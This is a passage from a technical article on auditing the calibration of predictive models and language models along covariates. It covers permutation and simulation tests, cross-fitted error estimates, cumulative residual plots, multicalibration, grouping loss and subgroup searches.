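To simulate data in which all confidences are right, the computer keeps each case's covariate and confidence but redraws whether the answer was right. It marks a case with confidence 0.9 as right with probability 0.9 and wrong otherwise. In *Is this model reliable for everyone?*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2023) use this simulation to test calibration in risk models. They prove that the simulation keeps the false alarm rate at or below the chosen level in samples of any size.

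This hypothesis is stricter than most audits of a single variable need, and a model can violate it with a VECE of exactly zero. For example, the earlier model's confidences are split evenly between 0.5 and 1, but it is right 75% of the time at both. Its simulated outcomes vary too little because a case with a confidence of 1 comes out right in every simulation, so the simulated residuals have a variance of 0.125, compared with 0.25 for the real ones. With ten age bins, a test at the 5% level would reject the hypothesis about half of the time, and the auditor would then wrongly blame age for a problem with the confidences.

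To test the hypothesis that the average gap is zero at every value, the auditor multiplies each real residual by +1 or −1 at random. This preserves the residuals' sizes, including any extra variance from wrong confidences, but removes any tendency for them to be mostly positive or mostly negative at certain ages. Multipliers drawn from a standard normal distribution serve the same purpose.

The method needs enough right and wrong answers in each bin. A calibrated model would produce the earlier bin of 20 right answers at a confidence of 0.95 36% of the time. But random signs give an average as far from zero only when all 20 agree, which happens about once in 500,000 tries, so the method would mistake this bin for strong evidence of miscalibration. Redrawing the outcomes is safer when confidences are high and bins are small.

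**The gap is the same at every value.** A model that is 85% confident but right 75% of the time, whatever the patient's age, fails both of the other tests. Its confidence needs the same correction at every age. To test whether the gap varies with age, the auditor gives each case the age of another case chosen at random, which breaks any link between age and residual.

The VECE suits this test only if the auditor first subtracts the overall gap from every residual. Suppose the gap runs from −10 points for the young to −16 for the old and averages −13. Because all the gaps are negative, the VECE is 13% both before and after the shuffle, and the test would miss the trend. After subtraction, the gaps run from +3 to −3, and the shuffle flattens them, which lowers the VECE.

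Shuffling also mixes cases whose residuals vary by different amounts. If a model is right 95% of the time for young people and 60% for old people, the residuals vary much more for old people, even if the gap is the same. Subtracting the overall gap and then randomly flipping the signs of the residuals handles this better, because each residual stays at its own age.

All of these simulations treat cases as independent, so they need a change when patients contribute several visits. SAS's *Assessment of Models Based on Aggregates of Residuals* describes the usual solution for the multiplier method, which is to draw one random number per patient and apply it to all of that patient's residuals. This needs many separate patients. There may be few or no independent groups when cases overlap in two ways, such as when each doctor sees many patients and each patient sees several doctors. Peterlin (2026),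 in *Asymptotic calibration of projected residual processes in multilevel linear mixed models*, develops a version for such data that first removes the group effects from the residuals, but this version applies to linear models rather than to right and wrong answers.

### An estimate without the upward bias

A test can show that a gap is real without saying how large it is. For the size, the auditor can rewrite the VECE in a form that does not involve absolute values of noisy averages. Let *r* be the residual, and let *h* be any function that assigns +1 or −1 to each value of the covariate. Then

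$$\mathbb{E}[h(V)\, r] = \mathbb{E}[h(V)\, g(V)] \le \mathbb{E}\lvert g(V) \rvert = \text{VECE}$$

The two sides are equal when *h* is +1 wherever the model is underconfident and −1 wherever it is overconfident, so the VECE is the largest possible average of *h*(*V*)·*r*.

This also explains the noise floor. The ordinary binned estimate takes the sign of each bin's average residual and multiplies the same residuals by it. In a calibrated model these signs are pure chance, but they always fit the data that produced them. If other cases supply the signs, the advantage disappears:

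1. Divide the cases at random into five folds.
2. Set one fold aside. In the other four, find the average residual in each age bin and record its sign.
3. Multiply each residual in the fold set aside by the sign for its age bin.
4. Repeat for the other folds, then average all the signed residuals.

The expected result is at most the true VECE, whatever signs come from the other folds, and it is zero for a calibrated model. The figures below use 1,000 cases with a confidence of about 0.8, split into ten equal bins. The true gap is the same size in every bin but can be positive or negative.

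| True VECE | Average binned estimate | Average cross-fitted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.2% | 0% |
| 2% | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| 4% | 4.7% | 2.5% |
| 8% | 8.1% | 7.4% |

The binned estimate hardly distinguishes a true VECE of 2% from zero. The cross-fitted estimate is biased low instead, because the other folds sometimes give the wrong sign for a gap. This seldom happens when the gap is large, and it lowers the estimate only slightly when the gap is small. In the running example, the bands with a gap nearly always get the right sign, and the estimate averages 0.036, the true value, with a standard error of about 0.004.

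Berta and colleagues introduced this method for the ordinary calibration error, where *h* is a function of the model's output, and proved that the estimate is a lower bound in expectation. Applying the method to age or text length extends their work, but the proof needs almost no change because it requires only that each case's sign be chosen without using that case.

Berta and colleagues show that no method can remove the bias entirely. Suppose a model always gives a probability of one half and the event happens with probability θ, so the true error is |θ − 1/2|. The expected value of any estimate from *n* outcomes is a polynomial in θ. Polynomials are smooth, so it can't equal |θ − 1/2| for every θ, because that function has a sharp corner at one half. The same argument applies to a single age at which the model's confidence never varies. An auditor can only choose the direction of the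 bias, and a lower bound is usually the better choice for showing that a problem exists.

The evidence from real classifiers is more mixed than the theory suggests. Berta and colleagues took the outputs of 176 two-class models and generated outcomes from a known calibration curve to compare each estimate with the truth. Most methods that choose and evaluate the correction on the same cases gave estimates that were too high in 69% to 98% of the simulated datasets, compared with 13% to 34% for the cross-fitted versions. But the default version of V-ECE was statistically tied with an ordinary ECE using equal-count bins in the size of its errors, and the methods that reuse the same cases were better at ranking models by calibration error. This suggests using the binned VECE to rank covariates, where every estimate has a similar floor, and a cross-fitted estimate to report the size of a gap.

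If the estimate is negative, the auditor should set it to zero only after averaging the folds, because doing this within each fold would bring back the upward bias. The usual standard error, computed from the spread of the signed residuals, is too small when the signs are uncertain, because the folds share most of the data that determine their signs. For a calibrated model with five folds, the true standard error is about 40% larger. An auditor who wants a p-value should run the whole procedure on simulated datasets.

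The same folds also give separate estimates of the underconfident part *U* and the overconfident part *O*. The estimate of *U* is the average of the signed residuals with a positive sign, counting all other cases as zero. The estimate of *O* uses the cases with a negative sign in the same way. Both estimates are again lower bounds in expectation.

### Adding up residuals in order

All the methods so far still need bins or a smoother. A cumulative plot needs neither. The auditor sorts the cases by the covariate and adds up the residuals one at a time:

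$$C_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k} r_j$$

The plot shows *C*ₖ against *k*/*n*, the share of cases included so far. The slope of the line joining any two points is the average gap of the cases between them. The curve rises where the model is underconfident, falls where it is overconfident, and stays roughly level where it is calibrated. Its height is harder to interpret, because the curve can be high and flat over a range of ages where the model is calibrated.

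In the running example, the curve rises through the thirties and forties, stays level through the fifties, and comes back down:

| Cases up to age | Share of cases | Height of the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20% | 0.012 |
| 50 | 40% | 0.018 |
| 60 | 60% | 0.018 |
| 70 | 80% | 0.012 |
| 80 | 100% | 0 |

From age 30 to 40, for example, the slope is 0.012/0.2 = 0.06, which is the gap for people in their thirties. The final height is the overall gap, which is zero here.

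If the model is calibrated, the curve is a random walk with no tendency to rise or fall. Its final height has the standard error σ = √(∑*s*ᵢ(1 − *s*ᵢ))/*n*, the same as SE₀ for a bin containing all the cases. In the running example, σ is 0.004, so the peak of 0.018 is 4.5 standard errors from zero.

Two statistics summarize the curve. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is its greatest distance from zero, and the Kuiper statistic is its highest point minus its lowest, counting the starting point at zero. According to Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues, these average 1.25σ and 1.60σ, respectively, for a calibrated model with many cases. Such a model has a 5% chance of exceeding 2.24σ on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic and a 5% chance of exceeding 2.50σ on the Kuiper statistic. In the running example, both statistics are 4.5σ, and the p-value for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is about 1 in 70,000.

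Tygert (2024) explains in *Cumulative differences between subpopulations versus body mass index* that the Kuiper statistic also equals the largest total gap, in absolute value, over any unbroken range of the covariate. If the true gap changes sign only once, the statistic's true value is the larger of *U* and *O*, which are both 0.018 in the running example.

The thresholds assume a reasonably large sample. In *Non-parametric inference on calibration of predicted risks*, Sadatsafavi and Petkau (2024) found in simulations that they were acceptable once the sum of *s*(1 − *s*) over all cases reached about 30. That takes about 190 cases if every case has a confidence of 0.8, and about 630 if every case has a confidence of 0.95. With fewer cases, the auditor can instead get thresholds by repeatedly redrawing the outcomes and computing the statistic each time.

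When age is recorded in whole years, many people share the same age, and their order within that age is arbitrary. The auditor can order them at random or add all the residuals for one age in a single step. *Calibration of P-values for calibration and for deviation of a subpopulation* (Tygert, 2023) describes both methods and finds no substantial drawback to either. The choice can still change a borderline result. One of the paper's examples compares satellite internet access in 679 Napa households with that in California as a whole, across incomes. The Kuiper p-value was 0.096 with random ordering and 0.139 with tied households combined.

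### From regression checks to calibration

The idea comes from regression model checking. Lin, Wei and Ying (2002), in *Model-Checking Techniques Based on Cumulative Residuals*, proposed adding up residuals in the order of an input variable to see whether the regression uses that variable in the right form. SAS software includes the method. It simulates curves by multiplying the residuals by random normal draws, and compares the real curve with 1,000 simulated ones by default. The simulated curves include an extra term to account for estimating the regression's coefficients from the same data. An auditor who tests a finished model on held-out cases can drop that term.

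Tygert's *Plots of the cumulative differences between observed and expected values* (2020) applied cumulative plots to the calibration of predicted probabilities, ordering cases by the probability itself. In *Cumulative differences between paired samples* (2024), Kloumann, Korevaar and colleagues instead order cases by a covariate and compare two measurements on each case. An auditor can use correctness as one measurement and confidence as the other, so that their difference is the residual. The paper's standard error uses the squared residual in place of *s*(1 − *s*), so the test is for a zero average gap at every value of the covariate and doesn't assume that every confidence is right.

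Sadatsafavi and Petkau refined the test in a way that suits errors of opposite sign. They separate the overall gap, which is the curve's final height, from the curve's shape. To isolate the shape, they subtract the straight line joining the curve's ends, so that the adjusted curve starts and finishes at zero. For a calibrated model, the two parts are independent in large samples, and the 5% threshold is 1.36σ for the adjusted curve, compared with 2.24σ for the original. In the running example the line is already flat, so subtracting it lowers the threshold but leaves the peak at 4.5σ. The true curve would reach the lower threshold with about 900 cases, compared with about 2,500 for the unadjusted test.

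A small average error can hide larger errors at some levels of predicted risk. In one example, a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack was built from only 500 patients and tested on 23,034 others. Its average prediction was off by 0.1 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.49). But the adjusted curve, with cases ordered by predicted risk, peaked at 3.34σ (p < 0.001). The model overestimated risk by an average of 8.6 percentage points for patients with a predicted risk above about 23%, and underestimated it by 0.4 points for everyone else.

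An auditor who orders cases by age instead can subtract the overall gap from every residual before adding them up. This has the same effect when the variance of the residuals is similar at all ages. When the variance changes with age, random signs give a more reliable threshold.

### What the cumulative test misses

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues argue that cumulative methods should probably become standard, because binned measures trade precision against detail and let analysts change the result by choosing the bins. They are right that the cumulative curve has nothing to adjust. But the test is still more sensitive to some patterns of miscalibration than others, and the auditor can't change that.

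The test is poor at detecting gaps that alternate rapidly. Suppose the gap switches between +6 and −6 points every 100 cases in a dataset of 10,000. The VECE is 6%, but the curve never gets more than 0.0006 from zero, or 0.15 standard errors, before it turns back. Kloumann and colleagues found in simulated data that oscillations weakened both summary statistics. Such a gap is hard to imagine along age, but a difference between weekdays and weekends could easily produce one along the date.

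A large gap that affects few people is a more common problem. If the model is overconfident by 20 points for the 100 oldest people out of 10,000, the cumulative curve falls by only 0.002 at the end, which is half a standard error. A bin containing just those 100 people would show a gap of about five standard errors. An auditor worried about the very old should examine them separately, whatever the cumulative test finds.

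Other tests are more powerful even for a steady trend. In the running example, a straight line fitted to the residuals has a slope about 10.6 standard errors from zero. Kloumann and colleagues acknowledge that methods assuming a particular shape tend to be more powerful when that shape is correct. But the line could have a slope near zero if a model were overconfident in middle age and equally underconfident among the young and the old, whereas the cumulative curve would show a fall between two rises.

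A recent comparison of tests supports using cumulative residuals alongside other methods. In *Benchmarking Goodness-of-Fit and Calibration Algorithms for Logistic Regression Classifiers*, Ebrahim and El-Kotory (2026) ran more than twenty tests on logistic regressions, with 10,000 simulated datasets for each scenario. They recommend five tests, including one based on cumulative residuals. All five were consistently more powerful than the popular Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which compares predicted and observed events in ten groups of predicted risk. But on real data about low birth weight, nearly every test failed to detect that a model left out interactions between its inputs. These results are all for models checked on their own training data, with cases ordered by prediction, so they are only indirect evidence about audits along a covariate.

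### Significant, and large enough to matter

With enough cases, any test will detect a gap too small to matter. Tygert's *Cumulative deviation of a subpopulation from the full population* (2020) tests calibration on the 1,281,167 training images of ImageNet, a standard image-recognition dataset. The Kuiper statistic is 0.033, or 112 standard errors, so the miscalibration is certainly real. To judge whether it matters, a reader needs the 0.033 and preferably the slopes, because the same total could come from a 3-point gap across the whole dataset or a 33-point gap in a tenth of it.

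It is just as easy to mistake a real gap for noise in a small sample. With 1,000 cases in ten bins, a true VECE of 2% produces an average estimate only 0.4 points above the noise floor, so a test will usually fail to detect it. A non-significant result therefore doesn't show that the model is calibrated. Sadatsafavi and Petkau also warn against using an arbitrary significance level to declare a model well or badly calibrated.

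An auditor can set a tolerance δ for errors too small to matter and test only for larger ones, as Feng and colleagues do. Their test searches over many variables at once, but the tolerance works just as well with one. To test whether a model is underconfident by more than δ, the auditor adds δ to every confidence (up to a maximum of 1), recomputes the residuals, and redraws the outcomes from the raised confidences. To test for overconfidence, the auditor subtracts δ instead.

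In the running example, suppose gaps of up to two points are harmless. We allow for this by raising the confidences from 0.80 to 0.82, which leaves a gap of +4 points for people in their thirties, +1 for people in their forties, and a negative gap for everyone older. Starting from the youngest, the cumulative curve peaks at 0.2 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.010, or 2.6 standard errors. This exceeds 1.96, the 5% threshold for a one-sided test of the curve, so we can conclude that the model is underconfident by more than two points for some of the younger people. With a tolerance of five points, the peak is only about 0.6 standard errors. The estimated gap for people in their thirties is six points, but 10,000 cases are too few for this test to show that the true gap exceeds five.

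## What a single covariate cannot show

A model can have no calibration gap at any value of the covariate or at any confidence level and still get every probability wrong. Suppose a model gives half of its answers a confidence of 0.6 and the other half 0.9, and a covariate *V* splits the cases into a low half and a high half. The four combinations, or cells, are equally common.

| Confidence | Accuracy, low *V* | Accuracy, high *V* | Accuracy, all cases |
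|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 (average) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Accuracy equals confidence throughout the last column, so the ECE is 0. It also equals average confidence across the bottom row, so the VECE is 0. Yet the model is off by 0.1 in every cell. A plot along *V* would show the accuracy and average confidence curves coinciding, however much data we had.

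When *V* is low, the model's confidences are too far apart, ranging from 0.6 to 0.9 while accuracy ranges only from 0.7 to 0.8. When *V* is high, they are too close together. This affects any decision based on a confidence threshold. If a hospital accepts every answer with at least 85% confidence and sends the rest to a doctor, one in five of the low-*V* answers it accepts will be wrong.

### The joint calibration error

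To find this error, the auditor has to compare accuracy with confidence among cases that share both a confidence level and a value of *V*. The *joint gap* is

$$g(s, v) = P(\hat{y} = y \mid s, V = v) - s$$

and the *joint calibration error* is its average size:

$$\text{JCE} = \mathbb{E}\,\lvert g(s, V) \rvert$$

It is 0.1 in the four cells. It is also the VECE of the pair (*s*, *V*), since Kelly and Smyth define their measure for several variables as well as for one. They leave a thorough study of combinations of variables to later work.

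The joint calibration error is never smaller than the VECE or the ECE. The signed gap at *v* is the average of the joint gaps at *v*, and the size of an average is at most the average of the sizes, so

$$\text{VECE} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lvert \mathbb{E}[g(s,V) \mid V] \big\rvert \le \mathbb{E}\,\lvert g(s,V) \rvert = \text{JCE}$$

Conditioning on *s* instead of *V* gives the same bound for the ECE. The bounds can be exact. In the running example, every confidence is 0.80, so splitting by confidence as well as *V* does not change the error, and the joint error equals the VECE of 3.6%.

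They can also be very loose. Suppose the two confidences in the table are instead 0.74 and 0.76, and the accuracies are 0.98 and 0.50 in the upper row and 0.52 and 1.00 in the lower row. The ECE and VECE are still 0, but the joint error is 0.24. So even when the ECE and VECE are both low, they put almost no limit on how large the joint error can be.

### Estimating it with a grid or a smoother

The simplest estimate divides the cases into ranges of confidence and ranges of *V*, computes the average residual in each cell of the grid, and averages the absolute values, weighting each cell by its share of the cases. Adding cells leaves fewer cases in each, which raises the noise floor. With 10,000 cases at a confidence of about 0.8, the floor is 1% for ten ranges of *V*. A ten-by-ten grid has 100 cases per cell and a floor of 3.2%, and lowering it to 1% takes about 100,000 cases.

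A joint estimate that exceeds the VECE is therefore not evidence of anything by itself. When both use the same ranges, the grid's estimate is never below the VECE, because the inequality above also holds for the binned figures, and the noise floor widens the difference. The auditor should compare the estimate with one from simulated data in which the confidences are calibrated, or take the sign of each cell's gap from other folds of the data.

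A coarse grid needs far fewer cases. With 1,000 cases spread over the four cells, the noise floor is about 2%, and gaps of 0.1 are between three and five standard errors from zero. Dividing each variable into three or four ranges is a reasonable start for a few thousand cases, although opposite errors within a cell will still cancel.

A smoother can replace the grid. The auditor weights each case by its closeness in both directions, with a separate bandwidth for each:

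$$\hat{g}(s,v) = \frac{\sum_i K\big((s_i - s)/h_s\big)\,K\big((v_i - v)/h_v\big)\, r_i}{\sum_i K\big((s_i - s)/h_s\big)\,K\big((v_i - v)/h_v\big)}$$

Smoothing over *V* and confidence together avoids the sharp cuts of binning but needs as much data. With 10,000 cases, a neighbourhood that covers a fifth of them along *V* holds 2,000. If it is also limited to a fifth of the cases along confidence, it holds about 400, and the standard error more than doubles.

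An auditor who suspects the particular pattern in the table can test for it with far fewer cases. The auditor multiplies each residual by +1 if confidence and *V* are both high or both low, and by −1 otherwise, then averages the products. The average is 0.1 in the example, and with 1,000 cases its standard error is about 0.012. This test can miss any other pattern. Three curves of the gap along *V*, for cases of low, middle and high confidence, are often enough for a plot.

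None of this extends far beyond two dimensions. Dividing confidence and three covariates into five ranges each makes 625 cells. An interval of ±5 points requires 250 cases per cell, or more than 150,000 cases in total.

### From no average gap to correct probabilities

Computer scientists who study fairness have sorted these requirements by strength. Let *r* be the residual and let *h* be a function that gives each case a weight between −1 and 1. A model is *multiaccurate* for a family of such functions if

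$$\mathbb{E}[h(X)\, r] = 0 \quad \text{for every } h \text{ in the family}$$

If *h* is 1 for people in their seventies and 0 for everyone else, this means the model's overall gap among people in their seventies is zero. When the family contains every function of *V*, the largest violation is the VECE, and the cross-fitted estimate relies on this fact. Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026) write the ECE in the same form in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, using functions of the prediction. Using functions of both confidence and *V* gives the joint calibration error.

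*Multicalibration* asks for the same thing at each confidence level separately:

$$\mathbb{E}[h(X)\, r \mid s] = 0 \quad \text{for every } h \text{ and every } s$$

*MCGrad* (2025), a paper on multicalibrating models at web scale, describes this as looking at the intersection of a score interval and a group, which is one cell of the auditor's grid. Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, measure how far a model falls short of multicalibration by averaging the size of E[*h*(*X*)*r* | *s*] over the confidence levels and taking the largest average over all *h* in the family. This error is at least as large as both the multiaccuracy error and the ECE if the family includes the constant function 1.

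In the four cells, the result depends on whether absolute values are taken before or after averaging across confidence levels. Let *h* be +1 for low *V* and −1 for high *V*. The average of *h*·*r* is +0.1 at confidence 0.6 and −0.1 at confidence 0.9. Multiaccuracy averages these two values, which gives 0, while multicalibration averages their absolute values, which gives 0.1.

| Requirement, for functions of *V* | The four-cell model |
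|---|---|
| Calibration (ECE of 0) | Meets it |
| Multiaccuracy (VECE of 0) | Meets it |
| Multicalibration | Off by 0.1 |
| Correct probability for every input | Off by at least 0.1, if *V* is a function of the input |

Lu and colleagues study calibrated multiaccuracy, which combines calibration and multiaccuracy, and note that it suffices for a growing list of theoretical tasks. It would not suffice for the hospital with the 85% threshold, because the four-cell model satisfies it for every function of *V*. The joint calibration error is slightly stricter than even multicalibration, because it allows a different *h* at each confidence level.

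The strongest requirement is a correct probability for every input. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, which introduced multicalibration, explains why a small sample cannot establish this. If an auditor looks at the outcomes and then picks out a set of people who did better than the model predicted, the model may have overlooked something about them, or they may have been lucky. If any set is allowed, there will always be a lucky one. The paper therefore limits the requirement to sets that a restricted kind of computation can pick out from the data about each person, such as those defined by combinations of four attributes or by small decision trees.

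Gibbs and Tibshirani show that when the true probabilities vary smoothly with *k* inputs, the error of any method that learns them from *n* cases can shrink no faster than *n*^(−1/(*k*+2)). At that rate, halving the error takes eight times as many cases with one input and 4,096 times as many with ten. Estimating the calibration gap at every combination of input values is just as hard, because the gap is the true probability minus the model's predicted probability, which is already known.

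*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that learning a predictor with a multicalibration error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε³ cases when the number of groups grows as a power of 1/ε, compared with 1/ε² for ordinary calibration. Halving the error therefore takes eight times the data instead of four. For calibrated multiaccuracy, Lu and colleagues find that about 1/ε^2.5 cases are needed if the predictor may randomize its outputs, and about 1/ε^2.67 if it may not.

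These requirements apply to building a predictor and don't carry over directly to checking one. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) shows that measuring how far an existing predictor falls short of multicalibration can take more computation than training a multicalibrated one from scratch. This difficulty arises with rich families of groups. With a fixed number of groups, the amount of data needed stays at 1/ε², and an auditor with one covariate and a small grid can compute every cell. Practical work mostly takes a similar approach. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) evaluates a fixed list of interpretable groups instead of searching an abstract class, and reports the ECE of the worst group.

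### Grouping loss

The four-cell model gives the same confidence to cases with different chances of being right. *Grouping loss* measures how much those chances vary among cases with the same confidence, including variation unrelated to *V*.

In *Beyond calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) describe a calibrated cancer model that assigns a group a risk of 0.6. Sixty percent of the group do have cancer, but it could consist of one subgroup in which everyone has it and another in which 20% do. A bank can deliberately ignore such differences within a group. As *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* points out, a bank that gives every member of a community the community's average chance of repaying a loan is perfectly calibrated for that community but disadvantages its creditworthy members.

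Let *c* be the true chance that an answer is right given everything known about the case, including *V*, and let Acc(*s*) be the accuracy at confidence *s*. The mean squared residual, known as the Brier score, then splits into three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[r^2] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(s - \text{Acc}(s))^2]}_{\text{calibration loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(\text{Acc}(s) - c)^2]}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[c(1-c)]}_{\text{irreducible loss}}$$

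Suppose all the cases within each cell of the four-cell model have the same true chance of being right. The calibration loss is 0, the grouping loss is 0.1² = 0.01, and the irreducible loss is 0.155, so the Brier score is 0.165. Someone who saw only the Brier score could not tell that a better model would score 0.155, because they would not know the irreducible loss.

The part of the grouping loss that *V* explains is the spread of accuracy along *V* among cases with the same confidence. The average squared joint gap is the sum of this part and the calibration loss, so the joint calibration error is at most the square root of that sum. An audit along *V* alone can therefore detect only the part of the grouping loss that *V* explains.

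Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound on the whole. They sort cases into bins of confidence, fit a decision tree to half of the data to split each bin into regions of the input with different accuracies, and measure the spread of accuracy between regions on the other half. For a bin of *n* cases with accuracy *a*, split into regions of *n*ⱼ cases with accuracy *a*ⱼ, the estimate is

$$\sum_j \frac{n_j}{n}(a_j - a)^2 - \left( \sum_j \frac{n_j}{n}\,\frac{a_j(1-a_j)}{n_j - 1} - \frac{a(1-a)}{n-1} \right)$$

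The bracketed term removes the spread caused by sampling noise. For a bin of 200 cases whose halves have accuracies of 0.7 and 0.5, it lowers the estimate from 0.0100 to 0.0089. This correction matters far more when there are many small regions. A region of 30 cases with 80% accuracy contributes about 0.0055 of noise, more than half of the true grouping loss in the four cells. A second correction removes the spread caused by putting different confidences in one bin. Perez-Lebel and colleagues suggest about 15 bins and roughly a dozen cases per region.

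They applied this to 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet. They found little or no grouping loss on the ordinary validation images, but most of the networks had a substantial amount on 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of the same kinds of object. After recalibration, one of the networks, ConvNeXt, was calibrated on average but still strongly overconfident in one part of the input space and underconfident in another. They also found grouping loss in a text classifier on five topics absent from its fine-tuning data, but no evidence of any on the five it had trained on. An audit on data that resemble the training set may therefore miss the problem.

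Recalibrating on confidence alone did not change the grouping loss in these experiments. Any strictly increasing recalibration curve leaves it unchanged, because cases that had the same confidence before the correction still have the same confidence afterwards. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) applies the same lower bound to the confidence of language models.

### A test for any badly calibrated subgroup

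Grouping loss is an average, and a small subgroup with a large error hardly moves it. Feng and colleagues test directly whether there is any subgroup in which a risk model is off by more than a tolerance δ. To look for underestimated risk, the auditor does the following:

1. Split the audit data in two.
2. On one part, fit several models that predict the residual from the patients' characteristics and the predicted risk.
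3. On the other part, sort the patients by predicted residual, largest first.
4. Add δ to every predicted risk, recompute the residuals, and add them up in that order, weighting each by its predicted residual.
5. Take the highest point that any of the cumulative curves reaches.
6. Redraw the outcomes many times from the raised risks, repeat steps 4 and 5 each time, and reject if the real peak is higher than 95% of the simulated ones.

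In symbols, with *ĝ* for a residual model and γ for the point at which the sum stops, the test statistic is

$$T = \max_{\hat{g}} \max_{\gamma \ge 0} \sum_i (y_i - p_i - \delta)\, \hat{g}(x_i)\, \mathbf{1}\{\hat{g}(x_i) \ge \gamma\}$$

An auditor can use a residual model to construct a covariate that puts the worst cases first, then run the cumulative test along it. If a badly calibrated subgroup exists and the residual model has found it, the curve climbs through the subgroup and then levels off or falls. The turning point indicates the subgroup's size.

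The simulation in step 6 takes the maximum over the same residual models, so it already accounts for the auditor trying several. Feng and colleagues prove that the test weakens only with the logarithm of the number of models, which is a good reason to try different kinds. When they audited a random forest, other random forests predicted its residuals poorly, presumably because the original had already captured the patterns that such models find. Kernel logistic regression, a smooth method, did better.

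They tried the test on a random forest that predicts death within a year, trained on 250,000 patients of a San Francisco hospital. The audits used between 4,000 and 8,000 other patients, a tolerance of 2.5 percentage points and only demographic variables. The test's rejection rate for underestimated risk reached 100% over 40 repetitions, more than five times that of the other tests they tried. They found little sign of overestimated risk.

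The test shows only that some miscalibrated subgroup exists. To find out which, Feng and colleagues shuffled one variable at a time and recorded how much the test statistic dropped. The drop was largest for age and predicted risk. They then drew calibration curves for different ages and saw that the model underestimated risk for patients under 60 with a predicted risk above 40%.

A plot against age alone could easily have hidden this. In an invented example, an audit includes 4,000 patients under 60, of whom 3,800 have a predicted and true risk of 5% and 200 have a predicted risk of 45% but a true risk of 55%. The gap is ten percentage points (2.8 standard errors) among the 200, but only half a point (1.3 standard errors) across all 4,000. The predicted-answer gap would be even harder to interpret, because its sign flips once the predicted risk passes one half.

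This test can detect only subgroups that at least one residual model has learned to recognize, so passing it shows only that those models found no problem. Dominique and colleagues chose it for their skin-cancer audit partly because, they say, it checks all the subgroups in the data in one pass while other methods check a short list, but this overstates its coverage. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) presents a newer procedure that tests whether performance falls below a set level in any subgroup above a minimum size, and the sampling can adapt as results come in. Like Feng's test, it does not have to identify the worst subgroup.

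### Learned regions in language models

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar try to map the badly calibrated regions without choosing a variable first. They represent each prompt to a language model by the model's internal activations at the prompt's last token, a list of numbers too long for ordinary smoothing to work well.

They train a small neural network to convert each list into a shorter one, then smooth the residuals among prompts whose short lists are close together. The network is trained to maximize the average square of the smoothed residuals. If a neighbourhood mixes overconfident and underconfident cases, their residuals cancel and lower this average, so the network learns to separate them.

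Without a constraint, the method could score best by isolating every prompt. Each smoothed residual would then equal that prompt's own residual, which is large because an answer is either right or wrong. To prevent this, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar add a penalty whenever the total weight of a prompt's neighbourhood falls below 20. A prompt has weight 1 in its own neighbourhood, so when the total is at least 20, its own outcome makes up at most a twentieth of the average. They choose the bandwidth and penalty strength by checking whether adding the estimated gaps to the confidences improves the Brier score on validation data. For test prompts, they average only training residuals.

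The first test of the method used 10,000 generated points with known calibration gaps. The points formed three clusters, and the model was overconfident in one, underconfident in another and well calibrated in the third. The overall reliability diagram looked nearly perfect, but the method's estimated gaps had a correlation of 0.95 with the true ones on test data. The method also recovered gaps that rose and fell in waves, except when the waves were both weak and rapid. For the weakest waves, settings chosen on validation data sometimes performed badly, and in one case the correlation was 0.56 lower than with the best settings.

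They then examined 12 language models on four datasets, for 48 model-dataset pairs. In the three multiple-choice datasets, confidence is the probability the model gives its chosen answer. The fourth dataset, HH-RLHF, records which of two responses a person preferred. They used the model's probability that the person preferred the first response, so the residuals there measure error in a class probability rather than in the model's confidence in its predicted answer.

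In each pair, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar marked off an overconfident region, where the estimated gap was below −5 points, and an underconfident one, where it was above +5. They measured calibration in each region with a smoothed version of the ECE. In 18 of the 48 pairs, the worse region's error exceeded the model's global error by at least 0.06. They report that this region held 41% of the test cases on average.

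The 41% figure is doubtful. The paper's pair-by-pair list gives region sizes that average about 26% for those 18 pairs, while another summary in the paper gives a median of 49.8%. The listed sizes range from 0.7% to 48%. The smallest region belongs to a model tested on roughly 1,200 questions, so it contains about eight of them. At a confidence of 0.8, the average residual of eight answers has a standard error of 14 points, yet this pair is one of the 18 and has one of the largest differences. Any region smaller than the whole test set has a higher noise floor than the global error, which biases the comparison towards finding a difference.

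Two checks support the larger regions. The researchers reran six of the pairs with different random starting points. The estimated gaps from different runs had correlations of 0.81 to 0.98 and had the same sign in 79% to 91% of cases. The researchers also shuffled the labels in the training and validation data 20 times and repeated the whole search. The excess error of the worst region was 0.049 to 0.135 with the real labels and 0.000 to 0.063 with shuffled ones, and it was larger with the real labels in all six pairs.

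The shuffled results are still a reason for caution about the count of 18, because in one pair shuffling alone produced an excess of 0.063, above the researchers' threshold of 0.06. Shuffled labels are also an odd baseline because they are unrelated to the confidences. The model therefore looks overconfident on shuffled data wherever its confidence is high and underconfident wherever it is low, and the network can learn this pattern. Redrawing each outcome using the model's confidence as its probability would show what the search finds in a calibrated model.

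There is good evidence that some of these models have large regions of opposite error, but weaker evidence about how many do and how large the regions are. Smoothing the original activations, without the trained network, mostly showed general overconfidence. It found a region worse than the global error in 58% of pairs, compared with 80% for the trained version. In several model families, the estimated gaps also varied more in larger models. But all 12 models were base models, without the later training that turns a language model into an assistant, and none had more than 14 billion parameters. The results may not hold for the much larger assistants that most people use.

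### A search or a named variable

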